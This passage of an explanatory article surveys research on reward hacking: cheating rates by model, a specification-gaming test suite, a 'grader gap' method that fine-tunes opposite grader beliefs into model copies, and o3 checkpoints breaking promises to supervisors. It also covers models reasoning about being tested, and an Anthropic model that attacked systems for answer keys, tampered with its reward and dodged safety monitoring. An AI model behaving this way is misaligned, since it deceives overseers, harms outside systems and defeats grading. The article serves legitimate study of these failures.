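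Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
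| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If each model made about 125 attempts, 0.8% is one case and 4.1% is about five. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these models and the bottom two could not.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) presents an open test suite of eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. Among the mostly older models tested, Grok 4 did this most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. The paper also compares four pairs of open models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after it. The trained model cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a cheating rate of 20% would rise to between 26%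 and 54%.

The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Training had included many math and coding problems, so narrow habits could explain much of the coding result. They explain less of the increase in settings such as sales and customer service, which are nothing like those problems.

Two of the settings come close to separating reward from task success. In one, a customer service agent must send every customer a link to rate the conversation, and the test measures whether it leaves out the link more often with angry customers. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one of them recommends replacing the assistant. Hiding the link or the message doesn't help solve the customer's problem or manage the user's inbox, but it may protect the model's rating. Even so, a model that leaves out the link could just have learned to end unpleasant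 conversations quickly.

Giving a model a way to abandon an impossible task, or telling it not to use a particular exploit, reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. More reasoning tended to increase cheating slightly, although every model cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

A low rate of cheating is good for users, but a model that rarely cheats may still be pursuing reward. If it expects the grader to catch cheating, pursuing reward leads it to do the task honestly.

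### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers can separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. The paper is from a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval for another end, such as avoiding changes to its parameters.

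Putting the grader's preference in the prompt is not a good way to test whether models pursue reward, because some models recognise the test. In one example, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a version of o3 answered 4. But in a similar conflict, GPT-5.5 sided with the user after reasoning that the researchers were probably checking whether it would.

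So the researchers trained the beliefs into the model. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and style guides that treated an invented fact as true, for example, that OpenAI's graders favour a certain coding style. They fine-tuned the model being studied to predict this text. The documents described what the graders favoured but never how a model responded, so the model had no described response to imitate.

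If a model were taught only one belief, its behavior would be hard to interpret. A model that learns that the grader likes a style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. In an early trial, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain style, the model decided that the leadership must support the law, and followed it.

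The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They made two copies of each model and swapped the preferences between them. For two coding styles, A and B, the measure is:

grader gap = (rate of A when the grader wants A and the other party wants B) − (rate of A when the grader wants B and the other party wants A)

If the first copy uses style A in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that always uses A has a gap of zero, and a model that sides with the other party has a negative gap. The researchers averaged the difference in log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), over many tests, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 on this scale, and a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70.

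Neither style in a pair was more correct than the other. One choice was between single and double quotation marks, and another between two ways of building a Python list. The other party was OpenAI's leadership, users of coding assistants, or, as a control, an invented EU law.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI had trained these checkpoints with reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities and had not yet given them any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

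On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so it is less likely that the later checkpoints had just become better at remembering the documents. The researchers' other checks didn't explain the rise either. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on one set of longer agentic tasks.

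A preference for single quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
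| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure. But it reasoned that the grader would only run the tests. It made the promise and then used the tool. The same pattern appeared in another scenario, where the model could avoid penalties by falsifying figures in a report.

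These results count against the other two explanations, at least for the late checkpoint. A fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't respond this strongly to a belief about the grader. A model set on finishing the task would have broken its promise in both conditions, but this one gave up the task 91% of the time after learning that the grader preferred honesty.

The 87% rate was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents. So learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, perhaps because the model already acted as if that were true.

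The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. The documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because a model may learn a fact from the documents and still not recall it during a task. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Checking the measure on known cases

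The grader gap is useful only if it is large for models that follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. When the grader and the users disagreed, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points. The version trained to please users did less well and slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks, perhaps because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

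A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding problems. A model could pass these problems by editing the test files, and both had learned to do so. The table gives the grader gap for one style choice on short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Before training on hackable problems | After |
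| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents didn't mention editing tests. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit tests, that wouldn't explain why its coding style followed the grader's preferences so much more closely. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader in general. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had developed a weaker tendency to reward hack.

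Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests why training might favour a general aim like this. Editing a test file earns reward only on some tasks, while working out what the grader checks can help on nearly all of them, so more updates strengthen that approach.

### More reasoning about grading, but little cheating

A model can also learn to reason about its grader without cheating. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how o3's reasoning had changed during the same capabilities training. The researchers used "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight outside the model's scenario. For example, the model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

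This reasoning became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming also increased in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed across the training tasks remained very low.

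The policy gradient formula shows how both can be true. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts, a model considers what the tests will check. This makes it more careful, so it honestly passes 60% of those attempts, compared with 50% of the others. The average reward is 0.51, and the expected slope for considering the tests is 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.51) = 0.009, which is small but positive. With a learning rate of 1, about 130 exact updates would raise the share of attempts with this reasoning from 10% to 90%, even though the model never cheats.

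A model can metagame without seeking reward, because it can think about the grader and then ignore it. It can also act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. In scenarios that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts, but acted in ways that targeted it in 39% to 42%.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, cites related results for Anthropic's models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training, and its behaviour changed mostly in superficial ways, such as style.

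Later training reduced o3's metagaming much more in one test than in another. In the scenario with falsified figures, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the large drop in metagaming means o3 learned to behave well for better reasons or only stopped writing about graders. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

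### Training a model on tasks it could cheat on

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it let reward hacking go largely unchecked. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus with a large amount of reinforcement learning on 80 tasks from real training runs, all of which they knew a model could cheat on. They called the model Hacker-Opus and considered it a plausible stand-in for what a normal training run would produce without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent cheating.

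Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on the training tasks, and it also did more serious things that those tasks didn't require. In simulations, it attacked computer systems without permission to get an answer key, including systems it had described as real and belonging to outsiders. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave dangerous advice when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and tried to get around safety monitoring. The checkpoint that training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

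That comparison shows that the added training changed the model. By itself, it doesn't separate the effect of the cheatable tasks from that of a large amount of further reinforcement learning, because the starting checkpoint had neither. Anthropic concludes only that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent security incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI found that it had rewarded some cheating in the training behind its own July 2026 incident.

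Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or where misbehaving wouldn't have earned a high reward. During the attacks, it expressed a strong desire in its written reasoning to satisfy the grader or score highly. The researchers describe it as seeking reward within each episode. Anthropic found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand, so it doesn't seem to please graders as part of a longer plan.

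Narrow habits are a poor explanation for Hacker-Opus, because it took long series of steps that no training task had taught it. The pursuit of task success is harder to rule out. A model trying to get its task accepted by any means would also steal an answer key and look harmless in a test where cheating gained nothing. The dangerous advice is better evidence that Hacker-Opus pursued reward, because the model gave it to match a grader's apparent wishes. Its willingness to tamper with the reward function is also better evidence, and Turner had not expected ordinary training to produce it. This evidence still falls short of Turner's full test, which requires a model to choose reward over finishing its task reliably and in many different settings.

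Researchers could use the grader gap to test whether Hacker-Opus pursues reward. They could teach two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether the grader accepts stolen answers, then count each copy's attacks. If the model pursued only task completion, both copies should attack about equally often. Ordinary alignment tests would be less useful, because Hacker-Opus looked normal on most of them. A developer who relied on those tests alone could release a similar model without noticing the problem.
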